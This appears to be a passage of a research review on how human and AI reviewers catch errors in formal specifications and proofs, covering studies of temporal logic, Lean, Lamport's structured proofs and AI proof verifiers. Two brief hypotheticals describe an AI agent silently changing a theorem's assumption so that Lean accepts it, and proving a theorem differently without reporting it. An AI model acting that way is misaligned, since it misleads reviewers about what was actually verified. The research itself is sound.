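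Siu and colleagues compared three formats: the raw formula, a version that replaced the symbols with English, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts, and a decision tree. On average, people answered 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, where random guessing among three answers would give 33%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, although participants tended to prefer the indented text. Longer or more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either.

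People judged valid specifications much more accurately than those that allowed blue to lose, which they got wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This bias is especially harmful in a safety review, where the reviewer's job is to find plans that lose.

Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28). Experts were also very confident, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so an author will learn very little by asking an expert "are you sure?"

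The experiment had 62 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect of format. Most participants were new to the notation, but unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the errors, because the text format used no symbols. Indentation and plain words make each condition easier to read, but the reader still has to imagine all the plans that satisfy the conditions together. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable, and found that none had tested this on people.

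The same laboratory then tried to make participants search harder. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar game in which 55 people judged specifications valid or invalid. Some participants only gave an answer. The others first had to draw routes that satisfied the specification, either three winning routes to call it valid or one losing route to call it invalid. For some of this second group, software checked whether each route met the specification.

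People who showed their work took roughly twice as long but were hardly more accurate. Accuracy was 62% for those who simply answered, 66% for those who drew routes and 67% for those who also had the software's feedback, and the differences were not significant. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the overall figure of 65% is less of an improvement on the earlier 45% than it appears. The affirmation bias was not significant this time.

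The routes suggest why the exercise did not help more. When a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly approved it were especially likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to follow it but missed the route that would have shown it was invalid. Three good examples show that good behavior is possible, but they don't rule out bad behavior. One participant found a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged". Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software generate them. An author could also help by showing readers the worst behavior the specification allows.

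Readers are also biased towards approval when the notation is more familiar. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions and conditions that the output was supposed to satisfy. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct conditions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases.

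One example in the paper is a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The proposed condition looks for such a pair among all i and j in the list "if i != j" (i is not equal to j). This was presumably meant to stop the test from comparing a number with itself. But i and j are the numbers, not their positions, so the test also skips pairs of equal numbers. For the list 3, 3 and a threshold of 1, the function correctly returns "true", but the condition rejects that answer. The symbol "!=" is clear, but the condition is misleading because i and j conventionally stand for positions.

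In most cases the programmers also saw a comment explaining the condition in English. These comments brought no overall benefit. Comments that were wrong, too strict or too loose could lower accuracy compared with exact ones, and they made the programmers more confident than no comment did. Adding a plain-language explanation may therefore not make a formal statement safe, because the two may differ and the reader may check whichever is easier.

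### What a proof assistant leaves to the reviewer

A proof assistant such as Lean checks the derivation, but the reviewer still has to check the statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms the proof relies on. The axioms are the easiest to check because Lean can list them. For example, if an author leaves a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", a special axiom appears in the list.

People have to read the statements and definitions, and Lean's notation can mislead them. For ordinary numbers, n − m + m = n is always true. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction on them stops at zero, and 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. The formula therefore needs the extra hypothesis m ≤ n. A mathematician who has never used Lean would have no reason to suspect that the minus sign works differently there.

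In their audit of the OpenAI results, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the proposition proved in Lean, the theorem in the published manuscript, and the achievement its authors advertise, which are easy to confuse after a successful Lean check. Lean certifies only the proposition. Someone has to compare it with the published theorem to see whether the two mean the same thing. Comparing the theorem with the advertised achievement is a separate task that involves scope, novelty and credit as well as logic.

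The reward proof could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its author asks an AI agent to formalize the claim. The agent can't prove it with the error limited to ε *on average*, because that version is false. So it changes the assumption to

|R̂(s) − R(s)| ≤ ε for every state s

Now the three lines are valid and Lean accepts the proof. The proposition it checked is true, but the published theorem still includes "on average" and is false. The announcement might be that accurate reward models are safe to optimize, which is much broader than either. A reader who sees only "verified in Lean" can't tell which of the three claims was verified.

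A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the intended meaning of the original. Several recent projects have measured how often formal statements are unfaithful. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested AI systems on translating mathematical statements into Lean. On 227 graduate-level statements, an agent built on GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, produced translations that Lean accepted as well formed in 87.2% of cases, but only 57.7% of its translations counted as faithful. The second figure is probably a little too low, since human reviewers judged 16 of 74 rejected translations to be faithful. *ProofVMM* (2026) lists other studies with similar findings.

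Proving things about a wrong statement may not reveal that it is wrong. *AuXSpec* (2026) is a collection of programming problems with formal specifications. Each specification has a condition that the output must satisfy and an executable version of that condition, and the developers prove that the two agree. Between the proofs and a manual review of 300 test problems, they found 14 errors in the specifications. Only the manual review caught nine of these, and by then the developers had already proved a theorem about each wrong specification. Such a proof can succeed because the condition and the executable version are wrong in the same way. The reviewers also passed two errors that were discovered only when somebody tried to prove something.

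### Testing the statement itself

If a proof can't show that its statement is the right one, a reviewer can still experiment with the statement. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that automatically runs three kinds of probe on any Lean statement.

The simplest test of a formal statement is to look for a counterexample to it as written. A second is to replace the conclusion with "false" and try to prove the result. If the proof succeeds, the hypotheses contradict each other and the original theorem is vacuously true. For example, a theorem with the hypotheses n < 3 and 5 < n is true whatever its conclusion, because no number satisfies both. The third test is to drop each hypothesis in turn and see whether the theorem still holds.

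Their running example is a function called clamp, which forces a number x into the range from lo to hi:

clamp(lo, hi, x) = max(lo, min(hi, x))

One theorem states that the result is never above hi, provided that lo ≤ hi. It needs this proviso. When the tool drops it, random testing soon finds a counterexample, lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1, for which the result is 1 and the upper limit is 0. A second theorem states that the result is never below lo, with the same proviso, but its original proof still works without the proviso. In the example, the reviewer rejects the second statement because it adds an assumption that the informal version doesn't include.

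Che and colleagues ran the probes on 1,527 Lean statements that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful, most of them AI translations of textbook exercises. When only counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses counted, the tool flagged 47 statements, 45 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.96. The other two are debatable, because the annotator had accepted them as faithful but both are false at n = 0, a case the exercise presumably wasn't meant to include. When unnecessary hypotheses also counted, the tool flagged 85 statements with a precision of 0.88.

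The probes caught only 5% of unfaithful statements on the strict reading and 8% on the broad one. The rest passed every probe because they were true and consistent, even though they differed in meaning from the informal text. For example, the translator might have put "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order, or stated the result for the wrong kind of number. A reviewer can find such errors only by comparing the formal statement with the informal text. The altered reward theorem would also pass, because it is true, its hypotheses are consistent and it needs the limit on the error. A reviewer could detect the change only from the words "on average" in the original.

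Qwen3.5-122B, a language model that read both versions, had far better recall than the probes, catching 87% of the unfaithful statements. But only 40 of its 78 objections to graduate-level statements were right. The probes suit a different job, since a flag from one nearly always deserves action, but the absence of a flag is little evidence that a statement is faithful.

The low recall gives authors a reason to keep the informal claim next to the formal one, and to make it precise enough to compare. If the informal version of the reward claim were only "R̂ is accurate", a reviewer couldn't use it to object to either formal assumption, since R̂ is accurate in some sense under both.

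A definition can also change after someone has reviewed the theorems that use it. If somebody rewrote clamp as min(hi, max(lo, x)), the new version would agree with the old one only when lo ≤ hi: clamp(5, 0, 7) would change from 5 to 0. Lean would still accept all the proofs, and the text of the theorems would be unchanged. Che and colleagues studied 229 pairs of successive versions of files in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. They assumed that someone had reviewed every theorem in the earlier version, 12,898 reviews in all. Their tool flagged 118 of these for another review because the statement, or a definition behind it, had changed in a way that Lean does not treat as equivalent. In 78 of the 118, the text of the theorem was the same as before. Another 54 theorems kept their meaning although their text had changed, mostly because of new notation.

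A reviewer who compares two drafts of a formal alignment proposal can miss a change in what a theorem means. The theorem on page 20 may be worded identically in both drafts, while a definition it relies on from page 3 has become weaker.

### Letting readers try examples

Readers would avoid several of the misreadings above if they tried the right example, such as a light that never comes on, a list with two equal numbers, or an empty range. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that makes it easy to try examples. An AI agent translates a written proof into Lean, and the software links each written step to the matching part of the Lean proof. The reader can then choose a value and see every step worked out for it.

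One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime for any integer x above 2. If the reader moves a slider to x = 2, the interface shows that x² − 1 = 3, which is prime, and marks the steps of the proof that no longer hold. The reader can also click on a claim to see which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it.

In the user study, 16 computer science undergraduates each studied one pair of theorems with the interface and another pair with an ordinary written proof and a chatbot. On questions answered from memory, they averaged 2.59 out of 3 after using the interface and 1.67 after using the chatbot. An instructor who didn't know which tool a student had used also preferred the descriptions of proofs that students wrote after using the interface. The interface made no significant difference when students had to put the scrambled steps of a proof back in order.

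Kambhamettu and colleagues measured comprehension and planted no errors in the proofs. Nobody has tested whether the interface helps readers find flaws, though there is some reason to expect that it does. A reader of the reward proof who could enter the 100 states would see that the third bracket equals 1, when it should be at most 0.01.

The worked numbers come from the AI agent's Lean proof, which may not follow the written argument. In one trial outside the user study, the written proof factored n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof substituted n = 2k + 1. Both arguments are correct, so the mismatch did no harm. But if the written proof were flawed and the agent proved the theorem another way without reporting it, the reader would be exploring a sound argument instead of the flawed one on the page. The most useful output for a reviewer might be a message that the agent could not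 make a particular written step work in Lean.

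## How proof layout affects human readers

When no proof assistant checks a derivation, the reviewer has to work out the claim made at each step and the earlier facts that support it. Mathematical prose often leaves both unclear. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has argued since the early 1990s that mathematicians should stop writing proofs as essays. In *How to Write a Proof* (1993), he points out that they no longer write equations in words, because a formula with named variables and a visible structure is much easier to read. He thinks proofs need names and structure too.

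### Lamport's hierarchical proofs

Lamport developed his proof format while proving that algorithms work. In a later note on *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls that he lost track of what he had proved and borrowed the programmer's method of breaking a large task into nested smaller ones.

Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, demonstrates the format on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The theorem is that if the slope f′ of a function f is positive everywhere in an interval I, then f is increasing on I. The proof uses the Mean Value Theorem, which guarantees a point between a and b where the slope equals the average slope from a to b. Slightly condensed, Lamport's version is:

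1. It is enough to take points a < b in I and show that f(b) > f(a). *Proof:* definition of "increasing".
2. Some x between a and b has f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). *Proof:* step 1, f has a slope on I, Mean Value Theorem.
3. f′(x) > 0 for every x between a and b. *Proof:* step 1 and the theorem's hypothesis.
4. (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) > 0. *Proof:* steps 2 and 3.
5. Q.E.D. *Proof:* b − a > 0 by step 1, so step 4 gives f(b) > f(a), which is enough by step 1.

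Each step is a full statement with a number, and the reason after it names the facts it uses. The last step is always "Q.E.D.", which stands for whatever the proof set out to show, so the author has to explain how the steps add up to the theorem. If a reason isn't convincing, the author replaces it with a smaller proof in the same format. The proof of step 2 becomes:

2.1. f is differentiable (has a slope) on [a, b]. *Proof:* step 1 and the hypothesis.

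2.2. f is continuous on [a, b]. *Proof:* step 2.1, since differentiable functions are continuous.

2.3. Q.E.D. *Proof:* steps 2.1 and 2.2, Mean Value Theorem.

A reader who already accepts step 2 can skip the lines that prove it, and on a screen they could stay hidden until she clicks. Lamport often writes proofs more than six levels deep. A step may cite only earlier steps on its own level or on the levels that contain it, because a result proved under a temporary assumption may be false elsewhere.

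Rewriting Spivak's proof as numbered steps exposed two omissions, although the proof is correct. Spivak begins by taking two points in the interval. That step needs a proof that the interval has two points, which it may not, since the book allows intervals with one point or none. The theorem still holds for those intervals because "increasing" is only a condition on pairs of points, but Spivak leaves the reader to work that out. He also omits a premise of the Mean Value Theorem, that f is continuous, which follows from a theorem 36 pages earlier that he doesn't cite.

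The reward proof makes a harder test, because it is wrong. It deals with the first and third brackets together, in one sentence. Lamport doesn't let an author write that one case is similar to another; she has to find a general step that covers both. Here π stands for any policy:

1. For every policy π, E[R(π)] and E[R̂(π)] differ by at most ε. *Proof:* by assumption.
2. E[R̂(p)] ≤ E[R̂(q)]. *Proof:* q has the highest learned reward.
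3. Q.E.D. *Proof:* step 1 for p, step 2, and step 1 for q.

Step 1 now looks as strong as it is, a claim about every possible policy, and a reviewer can object to it by number. But an author who believes the step can still write "by assumption" and move on. Lamport's own rule is to expand a proof until the lowest steps are obvious, and then to go one level further:

1.1. Over the training states, R̂ and R differ by at most ε on average. *Proof:* by assumption.

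1.2. Over the states that π chooses, R̂ and R differ by at most ε on average. *Proof:* ???

1.3. Q.E.D. *Proof:* step 1.2.

The gap in the proof becomes visible only at the extra level of detail. Lamport concedes that the format alone makes it possible to avoid errors, but that avoiding them is likely only with hard work.

### The case for the format

Lamport argues that his format makes false things harder to prove, mainly because of its effect on the author. Someone writing a proof already believes the theorem, so she tends to miss gaps. He advises her to imagine a curious child asking "Why?" after every assertion. In prose, each answer makes the proof longer and harder to follow, which gives her a reason to stop answering. In a hierarchical proof, she can put the answers on a lower level.

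Leslie Lamport supports structured proofs with examples from his own work. In the early 1970s, he was expanding a half-page proof from John Kelley's topology textbook for a class, and had written five pages before he realized the proof was wrong. About twenty years later, he wanted to use it as an example and reread it several times without finding the error. When he started rewriting it as a structured proof, he found the error within minutes. He and Martín Abadi also rewrote the proofs for one of their papers and found serious mistakes in almost every one, though the theorems were true. In their next project, some of the theorems for which they had sketched proofs turned out to be false.

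In all these stories, somebody finds the error by writing a structured proof, not by reading one. A mathematician looking for Kelley's mistake wrote a structured proof by hand and still missed it. He found it only after hours of work, when Lamport asked to see the proof and he began typing it up. The stories are therefore better evidence for reviewing a proof by rewriting it than for giving reviewers a finished hierarchical proof. A reviewer could use this method on an argument in any format, by choosing the step that worries her and writing out its proof one level deeper than the author did.

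Lamport also argues that prose proofs are often wrong, and for years he cited a figure of one third of published papers. *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019) traces the figure to George Bergman, an algebraist who read papers carefully for *Mathematical Reviews*, and corrects it. Of Bergman's first 51 reviews, 17 reported an error in a proof or a result. In talks, Lamport had described these as papers with false theorems, and Scientific American's *Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs* repeated the claim, but only eight of the 17 had a false result. Of all 84 of Bergman's reviews, 28 reported errors and 11 reported false results. These numbers may suggest that a careful reader can find many errors in ordinary papers, but they can't show that prose is to blame, because the papers are all from one reviewer's specialty and Lamport has no matching figure for structured proofs.

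### Objections from mathematicians

When Lamport first presented the format, at a mathematician's 60th birthday celebration, many in the audience accused him of taking the fun out of mathematics. According to Scientific American, some mathematicians at a later talk in Heidelberg felt that it would spoil the beauty of their work, while others thought it might suit simple proofs in teaching but not research. Lamport considers the objections he has heard essentially emotional.

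A referee of one of Lamport's papers found its long structured proofs tedious and complained that they didn't separate the routine manipulations from the surprising parts. This can hinder error detection, because a format that makes every step look the same makes it harder for a referee to pick out the difficult ones. Lamport agrees that he should have added proof sketches, short informal summaries that an author can put before the proof of any step. The journal's editor then recruited another referee to read the proofs, who found the structure very helpful when read from the top down. Lamport had noticed the same split among his readers in 1993. Those who checked for errors liked the format much more than ordinary proofs, while those who only wanted to skim liked it less.

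The mathematician Michael Atiyah disagreed about what a proof is. According to The Aperiodical's *Leslie Lamport thinks your proofs are bad* (2017), he compared a good theorem to a building, which doesn't fall down because of a hole in one window, rather than to a chain, which fails if any link does. This may well be true of theorems that mathematicians understand deeply. But the reward proof is like a chain, because it gives no other reason to believe its conclusion if the third bracket fails. An author who thinks her safety argument is more like a building should be able to show which reasons to believe its conclusion would remain if one step failed.

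### Putting the summary first

The term "structured proof" also refers to an older format, which Uri Leron proposed in 1983. Lamport gives a reason with every step, while Leron begins with a summary of the main ideas and leaves the reasons for later. Fuller, Weber and colleagues tested Leron's format on students in *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014). One of the two proofs they used was Leron's own example, a proof that there are infinitely many of what they call triadic primes, which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

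Level 1 gives the plan. Suppose there were only finitely many triadic primes, p₁ to pₙ. The proof will construct a number M that has a triadic prime factor but is not divisible by any of these primes, which is a contradiction. A passage that Leron calls an "elevator" then explains how somebody might think of M by trying two natural formulas and seeing why they fail. Level 2 defines M as 4p₂…pₙ + 3, leaving out p₁ = 3, and checks that it has both properties. Level 3 proves the lemma that if numbers each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so does their product. The ordinary version opens with this lemma, before the reader knows what it is for.

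Fuller and colleagues recruited 300 students from 50 leading American mathematics departments. Each student read one proof, in the ordinary format or in Leron's, and then answered questions without looking back at it. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the ordinary format first in each pair.

| Task | Calculus proof | Triadic primes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 63% / 76% | 67% / 74% |
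| Identify how claims are justified or used | 85% / 84% | 54% / 40% |
| Transfer the method to another problem | 61% / 53% | 45% / 38% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69% / 78% | 91% / 63% |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Readers of Leron's format were better at choosing a summary of the calculus proof (p = 0.043, which is weak evidence when there are several questions) and worse at recognizing a numerical example that followed the steps of the proof about primes. The format did not help with justification, the task closest to checking a step, and its readers did somewhat worse at it on the harder proof.

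Fuller and colleagues' interviews with 18 students suggest why. Fourteen complained that the structured proofs jumped around. One said that by the time he reached the support for a claim he had forgotten the claim, and he drew arrows on the page to connect the two. The summary seemed to help mainly students who already knew the method. Others understood it only after reading the details.

These students had barely seen the format before, and practice might have helped. A description of how the format works made them like it more but didn't improve their scores. An opening summary seems to help readers understand the goal of a proof, but to check a step they need the claim and its reasons close together. Lamport's format keeps them together at each level, although a deeply nested proof of step 2 can still put it far from step 3.

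### Explanations from the author and from the reader

Lara Alcock, a mathematics education researcher, tried adding explanations instead of rearranging the proof. Her "e-proofs" are slides that show the whole proof, with boxes around some expressions, arrows between related lines, and other lines grayed out. A recorded voice explains each part.

In 2010, Roy, Alcock and Inglis tested an e-proof on students. According to Fuller and colleagues, its readers did no better than readers of the plain text on an immediate or a later test, and did significantly worse on both than students who had seen the proof in a lecture. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis give a more negative account in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, reporting that e-proof readers retained less than readers of the plain text. Alcock and Inglis had helped run the original study, so they had no obvious motive to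 make its result look worse. The suggested explanation is that students explain less to themselves when everything is explained to them.

Hodds and colleagues then trained the readers instead of changing the proofs. Their training takes 15 to 20 minutes and teaches students to identify the main idea of each line and to explain the line using earlier ones or things they already know. In their first experiment, 38 students had this training while another 38 read about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then studied the ordinary version of the proof about triadic primes. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 on a comprehension test, against 14.2 for the others. The gap was nearly one standard deviation (d = 0.95), which is very large for such a short lesson.

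While reading, the trained students gave an average of 6.0 explanations that used a definition, theorem or idea not stated in the proof, compared with 3.2 in the other group. Finding a hidden premise requires the same habit of asking what unstated ideas a line relies on.

A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students. Those with the training moved their gaze between lines more often, as mathematicians do, and scored 7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for those without it. When Hodds and colleagues moved the training into ordinary lectures, with 107 students, the effect size was smaller, at 0.41 immediately afterwards, but it was still 0.35 when the students read a new proof 20 days later.

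None of these tests contained a planted error, so they can't show that trained readers catch more mistakes. They do suggest that an author can give readers too much help. If the author gives only a short reason, such as "by steps 2 and 3", the reader still has to check that the step follows, but with a full commentary she may not think it through herself. A journal or regulator could try the training by asking reviewers to write their own reason for each important step before they look at the author's.

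### Students looking for planted mistakes

Two studies did ask people to find errors. In the first, *How Do We Read Formal Claims?* (2023), Ahmad, Karas and colleagues recruited 34 computer science students at the University of Michigan and showed each of them proofs about seven algorithms, including binary search and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The researchers had copied the proofs from a standard textbook and planted mistakes in every one, such as a wrong starting case in a proof by induction (which establishes the first case and then shows that each case implies the next). The screen showed the algorithm, a figure, the theorem with its proof, and four possible answers, one of which was always that the proof had no mistake.

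The students chose the right answer about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for guessing. Those who had taken more theory courses and passed a screening test averaged 34.8%, and the rest averaged 32.5%. The two students with the most courses had the two lowest scores. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that preparation makes practically no difference, but with only 34 people in the study, they could easily have missed a real advantage of ten percentage points.

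The better-prepared students spent longer looking at the proof, 67 seconds on average against 46, but did not get noticeably better results. The students who scored higher looked back and forth between the parts of the screen significantly more often (p = 0.002). Students' ratings of how readable the proofs were had no significant relation to their accuracy, so a reader's report that a proof was easy to read is not good evidence that they checked it.

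Ahmad and colleagues suggest that teachers keep related material close together, so that students can compare it without turning pages or scrolling. They call this speculative, since every student saw the same layout. Frequent switching may help people find errors, but it may also be what stronger or more motivated students do anyway. Some of the switching must have been between the proof and the four answers, which real reviewers don't have.

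Harriman, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Ender*, did vary the interface, though with only 12 American secondary school students. All of them read geometry proofs in the usual two columns, with statements on the left and reasons on the right. Six had a static page, with the given facts marked on a diagram and the definitions shown separately. The other six used an interface called Ender, which updates the diagram at every step and draws arrows from each step to the earlier ones it relies on, like the arrows the student in Fuller's study drew by hand.

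Each student worked through three correct proofs and five flawed ones. One example proof concludes that two triangles are congruent by the side-angle-side rule, which requires two pairs of equal sides and equal angles between them. The proof establishes the equal sides, but its equal angles are not the ones between them. Ender marks the required angles in red and shows a question mark for the missing fact. The student can repair the proof by adding that the triangles share a third side, which supports a different argument for congruence.

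Overall, students answered 80.5% of questions correctly with Ender and 58.2% with the static page. The gap was wider for finding mistakes (about 36 percentage points) and correcting them (about 30 points). *Augmented Proof* (Harriman, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports similar findings.

The difference is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of layout alone, because the red marks and question marks point almost directly to the error. The researchers entered these marks by hand for each proof; the software doesn't generate them. The author of a flawed safety argument doesn't know where the red marks belong. She could draw arrows from the first and third brackets of the reward proof to the assumption, and they would look just as convincing as correct ones.

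The students' mistakes are more informative about layout. In both groups, the most common mistake was misremembering what the proof had already established, which happened 42 times with the static page and 13 times with Ender. Authors could reduce these mistakes, even without knowing where their errors are, by keeping a visible list of what they have proved and under which assumptions.

Such a list could mislead a reviewer if it mixes the author's assertions with facts the reviewer has checked. When designing the static page, Harriman and colleagues considered marking its diagram with everything the proof claims by the end, but in pilot tests this misled students into assuming that all the statements were valid. For the reward proof, an entry reading "both brackets are at most ε" would make this mistake more likely, while "the third bracket is at most ε, if the average error is at most ε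 on the states q chooses" would give the reviewer a condition to question.

### From students to expert reviewers

All the participants in these experiments were students, and an expert may gain less from the same help. Mathematicians already move between the lines of a proof more than students do, and they need less help remembering what "congruent" requires. But a safety argument can be far longer than a geometry exercise, and even an expert cannot keep seventy pages of definitions and conditions in mind. Numbered steps that cite their premises seem worthwhile for that reason alone. They also let a reviewer who doubts an assumption search the text for every step that uses it, as Lamport does to check whether a theorem still holds under a weaker hypothesis.

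A bigger difference is that the students read short proofs and had to give a verdict on each one, whereas expert referees skip a good deal. A hierarchical layout makes skipping easier, which saves time when the hidden levels are routine. In the reward proof, however, the false statement is step 1.2, underneath a step whose stated reason is "by assumption", so a referee reading on a screen might never open it.

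Researchers have since tried step-by-step formats on AI reviewers, which can read every line. To test whether Lamport's format helps human experts, an experimenter could plant the same errors in prose and hierarchical versions of a proof and give each version to different referees. If the hierarchical version were on a screen, the experimenter could also record which steps each referee opened. If step 1.2 contained an error, a referee who opened it and still approved the proof would have overlooked the error, while one who never opened it would have trusted the summary above it. Moving the step to the top level would help only the second referee.

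## How AI reviewers do when a proof is rewritten step by step

Testing a proof's layout on human referees usually takes two groups, because a referee who has found the error in one version will look for it in the other. The groups differ in skill, and some specialties have too few experts to average out the difference. Language models avoid this problem because a model in a new session keeps no memory of the last one. An experimenter can give the same model the same flawed proof in several formats and repeat each reading as often as her budget allows.

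What helps a model may not help a person, though. A model can make fifty separate passes over a ten-step proof, which no referee would do. Models also tend to get worse as their input gets longer, so cutting a proof into short pieces could help them for reasons that have little to do with logic. (People forget things too, as the students with the static geometry page did, so some of the benefit might carry over.)

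### A proof as a series of states

Theoria, a method Saldivar and Slivinski published in July 2026, starts with an answer that a model has argued for in ordinary prose. A second model rewrites the argument as a series of states. Each state lists what the argument has established so far, with the unknown at the top, which starts as "ANSWER = ?". Every move between states must be justified by a citation of a known result, a computation, or a fact given in the problem.

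An AI judge then compares the two states and decides whether the justification covers everything that changed between them. This check is stricter than asking whether the new state is true. A step can go from 2x + 3 = 7 to x = 2 by computation, but a step that divides both sides by y is allowed only if an earlier state contains y ≠ 0.

The load-bearing step of the reward proof might look like this:

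- *Before:* over the training states, R̂ and R differ by at most ε on average.
- *After:* over the states that q chooses, R̂ and R differ by at most ε on average.
- *Justification:* given in the problem.

The problem gives only the "before" line, so the judge should reject the step.

Saldivar and Slivinski argue that a correct judge will always catch a hidden premise in this format. Either the rewriter writes the premise down, and it appears as a change that no justification covers, or the rewriter leaves it out, and the judge rejects the step because it needs something that isn't in the state. The second half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a judge who can tell that a step needs a missing premise could have told the same from the prose. The format only gives her less text to check. If the rewriter had kept a bare E in both states of the example, the two lines would be identical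 and the judge would have no change to object to. The method therefore depends on the rewriter spelling out what the symbols mean.

### Testing Theoria on planted errors

Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that the step-by-step format would help judges catch hidden premises. They expected it to help with fabricated citations too, because each citation gets its own step, where a judge can check that the result exists. They didn't expect it to help with arithmetic errors, since a wrong number is just as visible in prose, or with misapplied theorems, since the judge has to know the theorem's conditions in either format.

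The test used 95 machine-generated proofs from 15 fields, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5, with web search, reviewed every proof both ways. The table shows how many errors it caught.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught in holistic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
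| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

Step-by-step review caught 12 errors that holistic review missed, and holistic review caught one that step-by-step review missed (p = 0.0017).

The results match the predictions, but nearly all the evidence is in the top row of the table. Holistic review already caught 41 of the 43 arithmetic, circular and misapplied-theorem errors, so no format could have improved much on that. Catching two more fabricated citations could be luck.

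The two conditions also differed in more than format. In the step-by-step condition, a separate call checked each step, and each type of justification had a specialized judge with its own instructions. The holistic reviewer got a single call. Saldivar and Slivinski say the comparison isolates the effect of the format because the model was the same, but a reviewer who gets ten attempts at a proof will probably find more errors than one who gets a single attempt. A fairer test would give the holistic reviewer as many calls and also show the specialized judges the original prose one step at a time.

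More attempts also give a reviewer more chances to object to something correct. On Theoria's main benchmark of 185 expert-level questions with known answers, the full system certified 105 answers, 96 of which matched the answer key. When two holistic judges each certified the 105 answers they were most confident in, 97 and 98 matched, so the methods were about equally precise. Theoria declined to certify the other 80 answers, even though 58 were correct, often because it could not express the reasoning in its format. A developer would learn very little from such a refusal about whether a safety argument was wrong.

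The methods made different mistakes. At least one of the three certified a wrong answer on 15 of the questions, but all three did so on only two. A majority vote among them certified 109 answers, of which 102 were right, slightly better than any single method.

Saldivar and Slivinski also mention that a change between steps is harder to find if the rewriter paraphrases the whole state when only one phrase needs to change. An author can avoid this by repeating unchanged assumptions word for word, so that any difference in wording is a difference in meaning.

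### A proof as separate modules

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (May 2026), Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues divide a proof by its claims instead of tracking what changes between steps. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof in ordinary mathematical English. The result looks a lot like one of Lamport's hierarchical proofs. Modules can sit inside other modules and inherit their premises, but they can't depend on one another in a circle.

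The model then checks each module in a separate call. The call includes the module, the premises it inherits, and the statements of the other results it uses, but not their proofs. The model takes those results as true, but has to check that their conditions hold where the module uses them.

In one olympiad solution, an early result is that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma misuses this result by assuming that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The rewritten module put the early result next to the argument that misused it, and the model caught the mistake.

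Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with holistic review by the same model on three benchmarks. They ran each method several times and pooled the objections.

The easiest benchmark, Hard2Verify, has 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, with a label for every step. After eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

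The second benchmark has 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error, with 109 known errors. The model reads the uncorrected version. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors, although the modular method missed fewer. Both also reported several errors per paper that weren't on the list. Some of these may be real mistakes that nobody has reported, so precision can't be measured exactly. The measured recall may be too high, because a reviewer got credit for naming the right place, such as "Lemma 4.1", even if its objection was wrong.

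The third benchmark also required reviewers to give the right reason. Barkallah and colleagues took 16 of the First Proof solutions on which the referees had agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct, and extracted 24 errors from the referee reports. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the modular method had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for holistic review. The modular method therefore found about 16 of the errors and holistic review about 13, a difference too small to support a strong conclusion.

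With more repeated runs, recall rose to 0.71 for the modular method but hardly changed for holistic review. The extra runs gave the holistic reviewer more chances to find each error, but it seems to have missed the same ones every time. This suggests that having more chances doesn't fully explain why the modular method did better.

### Rewriting and separate checking

The modular method changes both the text and how the model reads it. Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the method and reran it on Hard2Verify to find out which change helps.

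| What the model reads | How it checks | Result compared with ordinary holistic review |
|---|---|---|
| The original and the rewritten proof | All at once | Better throughout, but worse than the full method |
| The original proof | One call per step, with the whole solution in view | Fewer false alarms, but many more missed errors |
| The original proof | One call per step, with only that step and the problem in view | Worse than when the whole solution was in view |
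| The rewritten proof | Module by module, with every objection accepted as correct | Worse |

Rewriting helped even when the model then read the whole solution at once. But checking the original steps separately made the model too lenient. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as a holistic reviewer found in one call. A likely reason is that a step in ordinary prose doesn't state its premises next to the claim, as a module does, so the checker has to find them elsewhere in the solution or assume they are there.

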